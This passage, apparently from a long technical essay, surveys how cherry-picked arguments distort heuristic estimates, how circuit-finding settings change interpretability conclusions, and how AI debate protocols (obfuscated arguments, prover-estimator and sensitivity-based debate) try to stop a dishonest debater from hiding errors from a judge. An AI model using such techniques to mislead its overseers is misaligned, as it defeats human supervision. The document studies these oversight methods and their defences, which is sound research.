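For the coin flips, everything on the right except κ is zero, so κ = 1. Larger groups also have cumulants, each measuring what the smaller groups inside it don't account for. Cumulant propagation uses similar rules to carry them through the circuit and sets any cumulant it doesn't track to zero. This extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

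Christiano and colleagues report that tracking higher cumulants continues to improve their estimates, though they publish no experiments. Tracking them all soon takes too much computation, because a layer of 1,000 units has about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. The estimator again needs a list of which groups to track, and whoever writes the list can pick groups whose cumulants have the same sign. So even when the estimator tracks every pair, the explainer can still choose among the larger groups.

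### Estimates that cannot be true

Setting missing covariances to zero can also be inconsistent with the listed ones, as in the estimate of −1.2 for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². X and Z each had a covariance of 0.9 with Y, but the estimator set their covariance with each other to zero. The true average is −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z). Given the two known covariances, Cov(X, Z) must lie between 0.62 and 1, so the true average is between 0.04 and 0.8.

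A better default would be the covariance in the maximum-entropy distribution. In this distribution X and Z are related only through Y, and the formula is

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.81.

The estimate becomes −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42, in the middle of the possible range. This calculation is a numerical version of Terence Tao's advanced heuristic, because it treats X and Z as independent after accounting for Y.

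The error grows with longer chains. Consider a sum of five variables in a row with alternating signs, where each variable has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours. If we set the other covariances to zero, the variance of the sum is 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2. The maximum-entropy guess for those covariances is 0.9² for variables two places apart, 0.9³ for three and 0.9⁴ for four, which gives a variance of about +1. With 100 variables, setting those covariances to zero gives an estimate of −78.2.

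We could replace any negative estimate of a square with zero. Christiano and colleagues find this highly unsatisfying. It throws away everything that went into the estimate, and it amounts to guessing that the missing terms exactly cancel the known ones. It also breaks linearity, because the estimates for the separate parts of (X − 2Y + Z)² would still add up to −1.2.

Maximum entropy works well for pairs. When the listed pairs form a chain or a branching tree, the estimate is fast to compute, and for other lists it takes roughly as much work as tracking every pair. But the method fails for higher cumulants. Suppose a variable X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0 and a fourth cumulant of 100, and we don't know the sixth. If we set the sixth to zero, the average of (100X − X³)² is about −9,000, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Maximum entropy can't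 provide a replacement for that zero, because no maximum-entropy distribution exists here. We can always get closer to the highest possible entropy by making X almost exactly a bell curve with an extremely rare, extremely large extra value, but this makes the sixth cumulant grow without limit. In a related case with six variables, a maximum-entropy guess does exist, but the researchers knew of no way to approximate it without exponentially more computation.

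Respect for proofs would rule out negative estimates for squares, but it would not prevent cherry-picking in the ten-unit example, where all the estimates between 5.6 and 14.6 are possible values. The absolute values of each unit's nine covariances add up to at most 0.9, which is less than its variance of 1. By a standard theorem, random variables with such covariances exist, even if we set any of the covariances to zero. So every list describes a layer that could exist, and only the missing covariances can show that it is the wrong one.

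A maximum-entropy default would not stop selection from steering the estimate either. Suppose an explainer lists only two covariances, +0.1 between units 1 and 2 and +0.1 between units 2 and 3. The maximum-entropy guess for the covariance between units 1 and 3 is then +0.01. The true value may be −0.1, in which case the guess has the wrong sign.

### Choosing the parts of a trained network

Researchers who study trained language models seldom use estimators like these. They often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a subset of the network's components that is supposed to produce the behaviour. To test a circuit, they ablate all the other components, replacing their activity with something uninformative, and check whether the behaviour remains. Like the zero used for a missing covariance, the replacement determines what the omitted parts contribute.

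Researchers can replace a component's activity in several ways. Zero ablation sets it to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on a different input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), strongly influenced by ARC's ideas, turned resampling into a general test. A hypothesis specifies which components matter and what feature of the input each one represents. If the hypothesis is that a component doesn't matter, the test replaces its activity with its activity on a random input. If the hypothesis is that a component represents whether the first number is greater than 3, the test replaces its activity with its activity on another input for which the answer is the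 same. The test makes all these replacements at once, working back from the output. It therefore measures how well the model would perform if it relied only on the correlations in the hypothesis, much as a heuristic estimator assumes independence except where an argument shows a relation.

The score is the share of the model's performance that remains after the replacements, where 100% is the original model's performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. Redwood Research tried it on a small model that judges whether brackets in a string are balanced. The score was 88%, 84% or 72% depending on which of their claims they tested together, and the most detailed version scored lowest. They also studied how a two-layer model continues repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has reached "A" again, the model predicts "B". Their first hypothesis scored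 35%, and a revised one that let information flow along several more pathways scored 86%. An explainer can raise the score by claiming less, because a less specific hypothesis permits fewer replacements.

Redwood Research also described how a hypothesis can score well because it leaves something out, which is the same error as listing only positive covariances. A model may use a rule of thumb that works only on some inputs, along with other components that suppress it. On inputs where the rule works, those components only hurt performance. A hypothesis that ignores them makes the rule look more effective than it is, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits components that help.

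Selection can also steer the estimate by separating errors that occur together. If two error terms are always equal and each has variance 1, their sum has variance 4. If the test samples them independently, the sum has variance 2, so the scrubbed model can perform better than it should.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tried all 24 orders as hypotheses. The correct order gave an error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and orders further from the correct one generally gave larger errors. So researchers can use the method to tell better hypotheses from worse ones.

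*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also describes wrong hypotheses that passed because their errors cancelled. The replacements made the program do better on some inputs and worse on others, leaving its average performance unchanged. This happened mainly when the program was not doing well to begin with. In replies to the post, one of the method's developers suggested judging a hypothesis by the worst set of replacements it allows. One of the post's authors agreed that this would avoid the failures in their main examples, but expected other failures and a less informative score.

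The developers became less sure of what the scores meant. A few months after publication, one of them wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew how to interpret the scores.

### Different circuits with perfect scores

A simpler and more common measure is faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

(performance of the circuit − performance with everything ablated) / (performance of the full model − performance with everything ablated).

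A perfect circuit has a faithfulness score of 1. It should also be complete, meaning that ablating only the circuit should do as much damage as ablating the whole model. Completeness matters because, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains, faithfulness doesn't show how much the intact model depends on a circuit. Other components may compensate when researchers remove the circuit.

More than one explanation can pass both tests, which leaves the explainer free to choose between them. Suppose a model's performance on a task is the sum of the contributions of four components, worth +5, +3, +2 and −5, and an ablated component contributes 0. The full model scores 5.

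| Circuit | Its own score | Faithfulness | Score of the model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the +5 component | 5 | 1 | 3 + 2 − 5 = 0 |
| the +3 and +2 components | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 | 5 − 5 = 0 |

Both circuits are perfectly faithful and complete, but they share no components. One explainer can credit the behaviour to the first component, another can credit it to the second and third, and neither has to mention the component worth −5. A circuit with all three positive components scores 10, for a faithfulness of 2. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, notes that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc, and proposes two replacements. One rewards high performance, so it would favour this circuit, while the other penalizes any distance from the full model, including a higher score.

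Real networks can have many more alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

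They also tried the opposite approach, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for places in the network where its steps might occur. With only two candidates, they found 159 locations that passed the test perfectly, including some for each candidate. As they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one.

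Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one. The same researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These are toy networks, and nobody can count every circuit in a large language model.

### How much the analyst's settings matter

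The circuit found in a language model depends on the settings of the analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much for one task in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Mahale varied seven settings, including the method of finding circuits, the type of ablation and the measure of success, taking every option from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then wrote a short statement for each circuit, saying whether the behaviour arises in early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread.

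Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour is spread widely over early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it sits in a few components in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

Part of this disagreement arises because some settings select much larger circuits than others. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they pointed to, the disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits carry some information about where the behaviour arises, although two analysts with reasonable settings would still disagree more than a quarter of the time.

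Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success reduced the overall disagreement only from 73.2% to 59.4%, and requiring the same ablation reduced it only to 70.1%. Mahale did not study people who choose settings to get a particular answer, but anyone who ran the whole set could report either "early layers" or "late layers" and cite thousands of defensible settings in support.

The choice of ablation seems to matter a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined models that learn from examples to add 1 to every sum, so that 2 + 2 gives 5. Disabling certain components made the models return to ordinary addition on every test problem under all three types of ablation used.

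*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces this sensitivity to non-identifiability, which means that the evidence fits many explanations equally well. This matters less if the competing circuits do the same job, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Varying the inputs while keeping the task the same produced circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable. An explainer who chose among these circuits could change which parts get credit, but not what the circuit does.

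Mahale found that this could not account for the disagreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits' functional agreement was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both results could be right, because one study varied the inputs and the other varied the analysis. How much choice an explainer has may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident.

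## Do more arguments, proved limits or an opposing explainer solve the problem?

Supplying the missing arguments improves a one-sided estimate in the twenty-digit example, because after twenty calculations the explainer has nothing left to choose. But in their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues constructed counterexamples showing that added arguments, a proved limit and a rival explainer can each fail to protect an estimate.

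### More arguments

Suppose an honest explainer shows all of the first million terms of their infinite sum, f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + …, with s = 2/3 and patternless signs of +1 or −1. The estimate is now very good, typically missing the true total by less than 0.2, because the remaining terms have a combined variance of about 0.03.

A second explainer then shows only the positive terms beyond the first million. By 4.6 million, this explainer has raised the estimate by 100. The honest explainer can reverse the increase by showing the negative terms from the same range, but the other can start again beyond 4.6 million. Enough terms always remain to shift the estimate again, so no finite list settles it, and the estimate depends on who presents last.

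Finite sums do settle eventually, but late. The total of 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01, typically has a size of about 1. If an honest explainer has shown a random half of them, about 2,500 positive terms remain, and showing only those moves the estimate by about 25. In general, with n terms scaled so that the total's typical size stays 1, and a share p already shown, later picks can move the estimate by about (1 − p) × √n / 2.

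| Share already shown | Possible shift with 10,000 terms | Possible shift with 1,000,000 terms |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 500 |
| 50% | 25 | 250 |
| 90% | 5 | 50 |
| 98% | 1 | 10 |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 1 |

The honest explainer must show 98% of 10,000 terms, or 99.8% of a million, to bring the possible shift down to the typical size of the total. Adding up all the terms would take little more work.

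### Proved limits

Nobody can prove any limit on the infinite sum. If we could prove that a quantity lies between two values, respect for proofs would keep the estimate between them, and we might hope the estimate would also settle. Christiano and colleagues test this hope by clamping the running total.

Let S(N) be the sum of the first N terms f(x)/x^(2/3), and clamp it so that values below −1 become −1 and values above 1 become 1. X is the value at which this clamped total settles as N grows or, if it never settles, the highest level to which it keeps returning. Whatever the signs are, X lies between −1 and 1, so the default estimate of 0 can't be wrong by more than 1.

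Now an explainer shows only negative terms until they add up to −100. For X to be above −1, the remaining terms must add up to more than 99. The estimator treats their signs as coin flips, so their total has a mean of 0 and a variance of at most 3.6. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a quantity lands at least D from its mean is at most its variance divided by D². The probability that the remaining terms total more than 99 is therefore at most 3.6/99², or about 1 in 2,700, so the estimate of X falls almost exactly to −1.

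The missing terms actually add up to roughly +100, because they include all the positive terms that the explainer left out. This total is nearly impossible under the estimator's assumption that nobody looked at the signs before choosing what to show.

The explainer can then push the estimate to the other end of the range, and back again.

| Terms shown next | Total of all terms shown | Estimate of X |
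|---|---|---|
| negative terms up to 300,000 | −100 | about −1 |
| positive terms up to 2.4 million | +100 | about +1 |
| negative terms from 300,000 to 8 million | −100 | about −1 |
| positive terms from 2.4 million to 19 million | +100 | about +1 |

There is always another swing, though each takes more work than the one before. The explainer also needs far less than a total of 100. If the terms shown add up to −10, the chance that the rest contribute more than 9 is below 1 in 70,000. The explainer can usually find enough negative terms among the first few hundred.

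The proved limit always holds, but the estimate can still move across the whole range the limit allows. At either end of that range, the error can approach 2, twice the worst error of the default. A limit therefore protects an estimate only if it is narrow, and nobody knows how to prove narrow limits for the interesting behaviours of large networks.

### An opposing explainer

Instead of trying to outlast a biased explainer, we can appoint another with the opposite aim. The two take turns, and we use the estimate they end up with:

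max over π₁, min over π₂, max over π₃, … of G(X | π₁, π₂, π₃, …).

One explainer picks π₁, π₃ and so on to make the final estimate as high as possible, while the other picks π₂, π₄ and so on to make it as low as possible.

Adding an opposing explainer works quite well on the twenty digits. A single explainer could push the estimate of their sum up to 109.5 or down to 58.5. If one side always shows the highest remaining digit and the other the lowest, the estimates after each exchange are 90, 90, 89, 88, 86, 83, 81, 80 and 79. The upward side then has no digits left that would raise the estimate, and the last two low digits bring it to the true value of 78. The estimate stays between 78 and 94.5 throughout.

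Adding an opposing explainer works even on the infinite sum with signs of +1 and −1. Both explainers start with the earliest terms, which are the largest, and advance at the same pace. After each has given m arguments, they have together covered nearly all the terms up to about the 2m-th, so the estimate approaches the true total.

Christiano and colleagues upset this balance by letting f(x) be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average is still 0, and when s = 3/4 the true sum is almost certainly finite, with a typical size of about 2.3. Every argument still computes one term, and all arguments have the same length.

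A third of the terms are 2s, so the i-th of them sits near x = 3i and contributes 2/(3i)ˢ. Two thirds are −1s, so the i-th of those sits near x = 3i/2 and contributes −1/(3i/2)ˢ, which equals −2ˢ/(3i)ˢ. When each side shows its i-th term, the estimate changes by

(2 − 2ˢ)/(3i)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/3ˢ × 1/iˢ.

Since s is less than 1, 2ˢ is less than 2, so each change raises the estimate. For s = 3/4, the increase is about 0.14/i^(3/4). These increases add up to infinity, so the estimate grows without limit even though both sides play optimally.

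The error arises because the upward explainer gets through its terms faster than the downward explainer. After m exchanges, the upward explainer has shown the 2s up to about 3m, but the downward explainer has shown the −1s only up to about 1.5m. The estimate is therefore complete up to about 1.5m but contains only positive terms between 1.5m and 3m, which make it too high by about 0.56 × m^(1/4). That is an error of about 6 after 10,000 exchanges, 18 after a million and 56 after 100 million.

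Neither side says anything false, and the downward side has enough arguments to cancel all of its opponent's, but it needs two arguments to answer each one. A judge who knew this could give the downward side two turns for each of its opponent's, and the estimate would then converge. But the right ratio depends on how the terms are distributed, and the judge would have to learn that from someone.

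The same imbalance could easily arise in a network. Suppose a layer has 25 units, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is the square of their sum. Of the 300 pairs of units, 100 have a covariance of +0.04 and 200 have a covariance of −0.02. These covariances sum to zero, so the true average output is 25. An explainer who lists only the positive pairs raises the estimate to 33. If an opponent then lists 100 negative pairs to match, the estimate is still too high, at 25 + 2 × (4 − 2) = 29.

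Christiano and colleagues add that combining the uneven terms with a variant of the clamped sum would give a debate that oscillates for ever.

### Turning omissions into false statements

In these contests the estimator only adds up what each side shows. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems, gives the opponent more power by letting it dispute specific claims. One system, Alice, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. Another, Bob, picks one to dispute, and Alice breaks that one down further. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

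Suppose Alice and Bob debate the total of a million terms. Alice must state the total, then the subtotals of the two halves, which have to add up to it. Bob points to the half with the wrong subtotal, and Alice splits that half again. After 20 splits, a single term remains, and the judge computes it. Every subtotal has to include the negative terms, so if Alice leaves any out, a subtotal will be wrong and Bob can trace the error to a false term. The uneven values of 2 and −1 give neither side an advantage.

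*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that whenever a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log s + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion gates, that is 33 bits.

The judge saves effort because the debaters do the work. Bob has to know which subtotal is wrong, and for a patternless sum that may mean computing every term. If Bob can't do this, Alice can hide an error where neither of them could find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can still claim that the number is prime, split the range of possible factors into intervals and say that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims about the intervals is false, but Bob can't tell which. As in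 the uneven sum, one side can make its case with far less work than the other needs to answer it.

### An opponent who gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the error. Alice is the "prover" and Bob the "estimator", although Bob is a rival debater and not a fixed procedure like G. A debate runs as follows:

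1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice predicts whether Bob's probability will prove too high or too low, and then breaks the question into a few subquestions.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the subquestions. Alice gains if these new probabilities bear out the prediction and loses if they point the other way.
4. Alice chooses one subquestion, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
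5. At the bottom, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

The stakes rise each round, so one late, well-founded correction outweighs all of Alice's earlier losses. Suppose Alice has hidden one error among ten subclaims and neither side can find it. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably continue with a true one, on which Bob is wrong by only 0.1. If Alice hides the error again in the next round, Bob is wrong by only about 0.01. Hiding the error therefore earns Alice very little. Under the older rules, Bob had to name the false subclaim, and a random guess would have failed nine times out of ten.

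The guarantee has two parts. An honest Alice can secure a certain minimum payoff against any Bob if two assumptions hold. If Alice often answers wrongly, some Bob can hold Alice's average payoff below that minimum, even when the assumptions fail. Bob's effort is Alice's multiplied by a factor that grows like 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for q = 10, so Alice can split each claim into only a few parts.

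The two assumptions are that Alice can answer every subquestion correctly and that the way of breaking up the question is stable. A way of breaking up a question is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

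If both assumptions hold for nearly all questions and training reaches an equilibrium, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly. But with ρ = 4 and three levels of subquestions, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires each assumption to hold on all but about 1 in 25,600 questions.

Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with a simpler task. Alice states an answer to every subquestion. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to these answers, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subquestion at random, with probabilities calculated to favour those that matter most.

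They illustrate this with a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is actually false, at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so checking one of them at random exposes Alice about one time in four. If Alice says that only 50 papers support it, miscounting a single paper could make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The sensitivity ρ is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second.

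With d levels of subquestions, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate, and repeating the debate brings that probability as close to 1 as we like. This guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the 2025 result holds only on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only human judgments and no information about how they arise.

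### The uneven sum under the newer rules

We can try this last protocol on the first million terms of the sum with values 2 and −1, again with s = 3/4. Suppose Alice claims that they add up to 2.3, when the true total is 0 or less. She must state a value for every term, so she has to report some of the −1s as 2s, and these false values must raise the total by at least 2.3. If all of the claimed 2s were really −1s, the total would drop by about 123. So if Bob checks one of the claimed 2s at random, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight, his chance of exposing a false value is at least 2.3/123, or about 1 in 53. After 250 checks, the chance that he has caught Alice is about 99%.

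By comparison, when two explainers just alternate and the upward one has reached the millionth term, the estimate is about 13 too high. The new rules do much better on this finite sum, but they don't work for the infinite one. The more terms the debate covers, the more sensitive the total is to them. With a trillion terms, each check succeeds only about once in 1,700 tries, and no finite list covers every term of the infinite sum.

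A cap on sensitivity can also make an honest Alice lose. If the rules limit ρ to 10, Alice loses even when the claimed total is correct, because the terms cancel too closely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same drawback in the 2025 protocol and describe this as erring on the side of safety. The protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, so it rejects both. This keeps a selective explainer from winning with a false claim, but it leaves some questions unanswered even though both debaters know the answer.

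The protocols also assume more knowledge than is usually available for heuristic arguments, since a heuristic estimator is meant for cases in which nobody knows all the answers. Alice can list the values of a million terms, but nobody can list a network's behaviour on every possible input. She would instead have to break a claim about the network into subclaims about its structure, know the answer to each one, and end with claims that a human can judge.

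Beth Barnes, who described the problem of obfuscated arguments in a 2020 post, was impressed by the technical work on prover-estimator debate. But Barnes did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and called the paper's title a bit misleading.

The first attempt to train AI systems under these rules did not make them reliably truthful. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model debate answers to questions about long reading passages, while larger models judged the final claims. The debaters settled into exploiting weaknesses in Bob's probabilities or into exchanges that conveyed nothing.

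Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the rules reward in theory and what models learn in training. They argue that small scale alone does not explain it, but their experiment can't settle that, because the models were tiny compared with the systems that debate is meant to supervise. They also trained Bob to give accurate probabilities, whereas in the theory Bob plays to minimize Alice's payoff. The result is a reason for caution about training, but it doesn't contradict the theorem.

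### Well-behaved quantities

Despite their counterexamples, Christiano and colleagues still regard a heuristic estimate as a reasonable belief if nobody cherry-picked the arguments behind it. They also suspect that the failures to converge affect only "poorly behaved" quantities, and that some analogue of absolute convergence would rule them out.

The sum with s = 2, which converges absolutely, is an example. Once an honest explainer has shown the first 100 terms, the absolute values of the remaining terms add up to less than 0.01, so the choice of later terms can hardly change the estimate. An opposing explainer also helps here, even with values of 2 and −1, because each side has only a finite amount to add and neither can stay ahead for ever.

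The condition needs a different form for a neural network. A finite network has finitely many covariances, so their sizes always have a finite total, yet selection can still distort the estimate badly. The condition should instead limit how large that total is compared with what remains after the terms cancel. The sensitivity ρ measures something close to this. When many terms have equal size but different signs, ρ is about 1 plus the number of terms divided by the margin between the two signs. If two thirds of the terms share a sign, the margin is a third of the terms, and ρ is about 1 + 3 = 4. For 10,000 random signs with a typical margin of 100, ρ is about 101. A bound on ρ could be the missing condition, at least for questions with a yes-or-no answer.

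Nobody has found a definition that covers heuristic estimates in general. Christiano and colleagues were disappointed that a proved limit on the quantity is not enough, since that would have been easy to check. They want an estimator that quickly reaches a reasonable estimate and keeps it when further arguments arrive. If a subtler kind of cherry-picking could prevent this for any quantity at all, they write, that goal would be impossible and the project of formalizing heuristic arguments would be in doubt. Two years later, they still listed cherry-picked arguments among the main unsolved problems.

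## What would it mean for a conclusion to withstand argument selection?

A conclusion withstands selection if an explainer cannot overturn it by adding more true arguments. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues define this idea precisely in several ways. The strictest definition requires that the estimate not change, whatever arguments are added. A much weaker one requires only that there is always a further reply to arguments against a true statement, and a third also limits the length of that reply.

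### An estimate that stays put

Under the strictest standard, which we can call anchoring, one argument fixes the estimate for good. A quantity X is anchored at the value μ if

∃π ∀Π ∋ π: G(X | Π) ≈ μ.

A conclusion withstands argument selection if there is an argument π such that every set of arguments containing π gives an estimate close to μ. Whoever supplies π has to go first, so opponents can study it before choosing which arguments to add.

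In the twenty-digit example, all twenty calculations together fix the sum at 78. Any nineteen put the estimate within 4.5 of that, because the remaining digit can move it by at most 4.5. Nothing fixes the estimate for the infinite sums, where an explainer can keep pushing it up and down forever.

Christiano and colleagues want to support conclusions that nobody can reach by full calculation, such as the number of twin prime pairs below 2²⁵⁶. The usual heuristic argument, with its 30% correction, gives about 5 × 10⁷². The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further corrections are needed, so a sizeable one would contradict it and be a major surprise in number theory. So if an added argument changes the estimate much, the estimator has probably accepted something it should have rejected.

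An explainer could still raise the estimate by listing true twin prime pairs one at a time. Below 10,000, the formula predicts about 214 pairs, and the true number is 205. If an estimator uses the average density of pairs as its default for each number, each listed pair adds almost 1, and the full list nearly doubles the estimate to above 400. Below 2²⁵⁶, a list of a trillion pairs would change the estimate by less than one part in 10⁶⁰.

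The other example is SHA-256, a widely used procedure that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce all zeros? If we presume independence at every step, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Anyone can lower this estimate by about 0.37 × 2⁻²⁵⁶ by running SHA-256 on one input and showing that the result is not all zeros, which removes one of the 2²⁵⁶ chances. Christiano and colleagues expect revisions of that size, but say that a revision of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes. Reaching 2⁻¹²⁸ by checking individual inputs would require about 9 × 10³⁸ of them, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion billion per second.

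Taken literally, though, the formula fails for SHA-256. If an input that gives all zeros exists, writing it down and running the procedure is a short argument that proves it. This would raise the estimate from 63% to 100%, and an estimator that respects proofs would have to accept it. If no such input exists, an exhaustive check would lower the estimate to 0. The 63% estimate therefore withstands only arguments that somebody could realistically find, but the formula doesn't include that restriction.

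Other conclusions have so much room for error that selection barely matters. Christiano and colleagues imagine a function f that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no apparent pattern or bias. The sum f(1) + … + f(N) should be near N/2, so it is almost certainly more than 0.01N for every N above 100, but they think this may well be impossible to prove.

By default, the chance that the statement fails is about 4 in 10²⁹. Suppose that 50 of the first 101 values are 0 and an explainer shows only those. The estimator treats the other 51 as coin flips, and the statement fails at N = 101 only if at most one of them is 1, which has probability 52/2⁵¹, or about 1 in 40 trillion. The explainer has made failure look hundreds of trillions of times more likely, but its estimated probability is still negligible.

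### Testing estimators on unseen cases

A good estimator should accept valid heuristic arguments and reject spurious ones, but nobody has defined "spurious". We can't define a spurious argument as one that makes the estimate worse, because valid arguments sometimes do that by chance.

Christiano and colleagues get around this by collecting cases in which a large revision would be surprising. Each case consists of a quantity, an informal argument about it and the value μ that the argument supports. An estimator passes if a formal version of the argument keeps its estimate near μ. Writing the formal version may take a lot of work but should be straightforward.

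A designer could pass any fixed list of cases by building the answers into the estimator, so the test needs cases the designer has not seen. In 2022 the authors planned to keep a large private set of such cases. They also suggested looking for an estimator too simple to store answers. They expected even number theory to be difficult, because many of its conjectures rest on arguments devised for a single problem.

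Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how the center's work turned in 2025 towards outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, which it considers a more concrete goal. The center has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on the center's estimation algorithms for networks with random weights. Such a contest can show which algorithm is more accurate, but not how an algorithm would perform against a hostile explainer.

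The anchoring test also depends on experts being right about what would be surprising. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many but very sparse solutions, and in 1988 mathematicians found some. In the smallest, d is 422,481. An estimator anchored to that prediction would have been right. But the same kind of reasoning also predicts solutions to a³ + b³ = c³, so an anchored estimator would have rejected the correct argument that none exist.

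### A reply to every attack

Christiano and colleagues call an estimator sound if nobody can argue a true statement down to probability zero beyond all reply. If G(φ | Π) is the estimated probability of a statement φ, soundness means that for every true φ

inf over π⁻ of sup over π⁺ of G(φ | π⁻, π⁺) > 0.

Here π⁻ is any finite set of arguments against φ, and π⁺ is any finite set of arguments in reply. The supremum (sup) is the highest level that replies can raise the estimate to, or arbitrarily close to. The infimum (inf) is the lowest that an attacker can force this level to be. So for each true statement, a reply must always be able to restore the estimate to some fixed probability above zero.

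The counterargument that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even raised from 0 to 1 the probability that only finitely many pairs of neighbouring numbers are both prime.

If a deductive estimator is sound, every true statement about all whole numbers must have an argument that explains why it is plausible, so no such pattern can hold forever by pure coincidence. Such a statement combines infinitely many cases. By default, the estimator multiplies their probabilities, and the product is 0 unless the probabilities approach 1 quickly.

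The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Among the odd primes below 100, the count is 13 to 11. Remainder 3 is ahead almost all the time, though by default we would expect neither side to lead consistently. Many decades later, mathematicians found a heuristic explanation. The even split should hold for primes and their powers taken together. The square of an odd prime always leaves a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves must leave a remainder of 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues judge that a significant majority of well-studied regularities now have an adequate explanation of this sort, though often no proof.

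The best candidate for a counterexample the authors know of is the consistency of strong axiom systems such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If each of the infinitely many possible proofs had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, ZFC would almost surely be inconsistent. A possible reply is that the axioms describe sets built in stages from simpler sets, which gives some reason to expect the axioms to be consistent. The authors think nobody can judge whether this reply is good enough without a much clearer idea of how the estimator would work.

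An estimator can also be sound and useless. Consider one that simply believes the longest argument it has seen. Whatever the attack on a true statement, a slightly longer reply takes the estimate back to 1, so the estimator is sound. It would do the same for any false statement. Other estimators pass almost as easily:

- One never assigns probability 0 without a disproof.
- One accepts lists of examples as evidence, and a true general statement has an endless supply of examples.
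- One always holds out some hope that an unknown reason will turn up.

If we reverse the order of the quantifiers, the defence has to come first:

sup over π⁺ of inf over π⁻ of G(φ | π⁺, π⁻) > 0.

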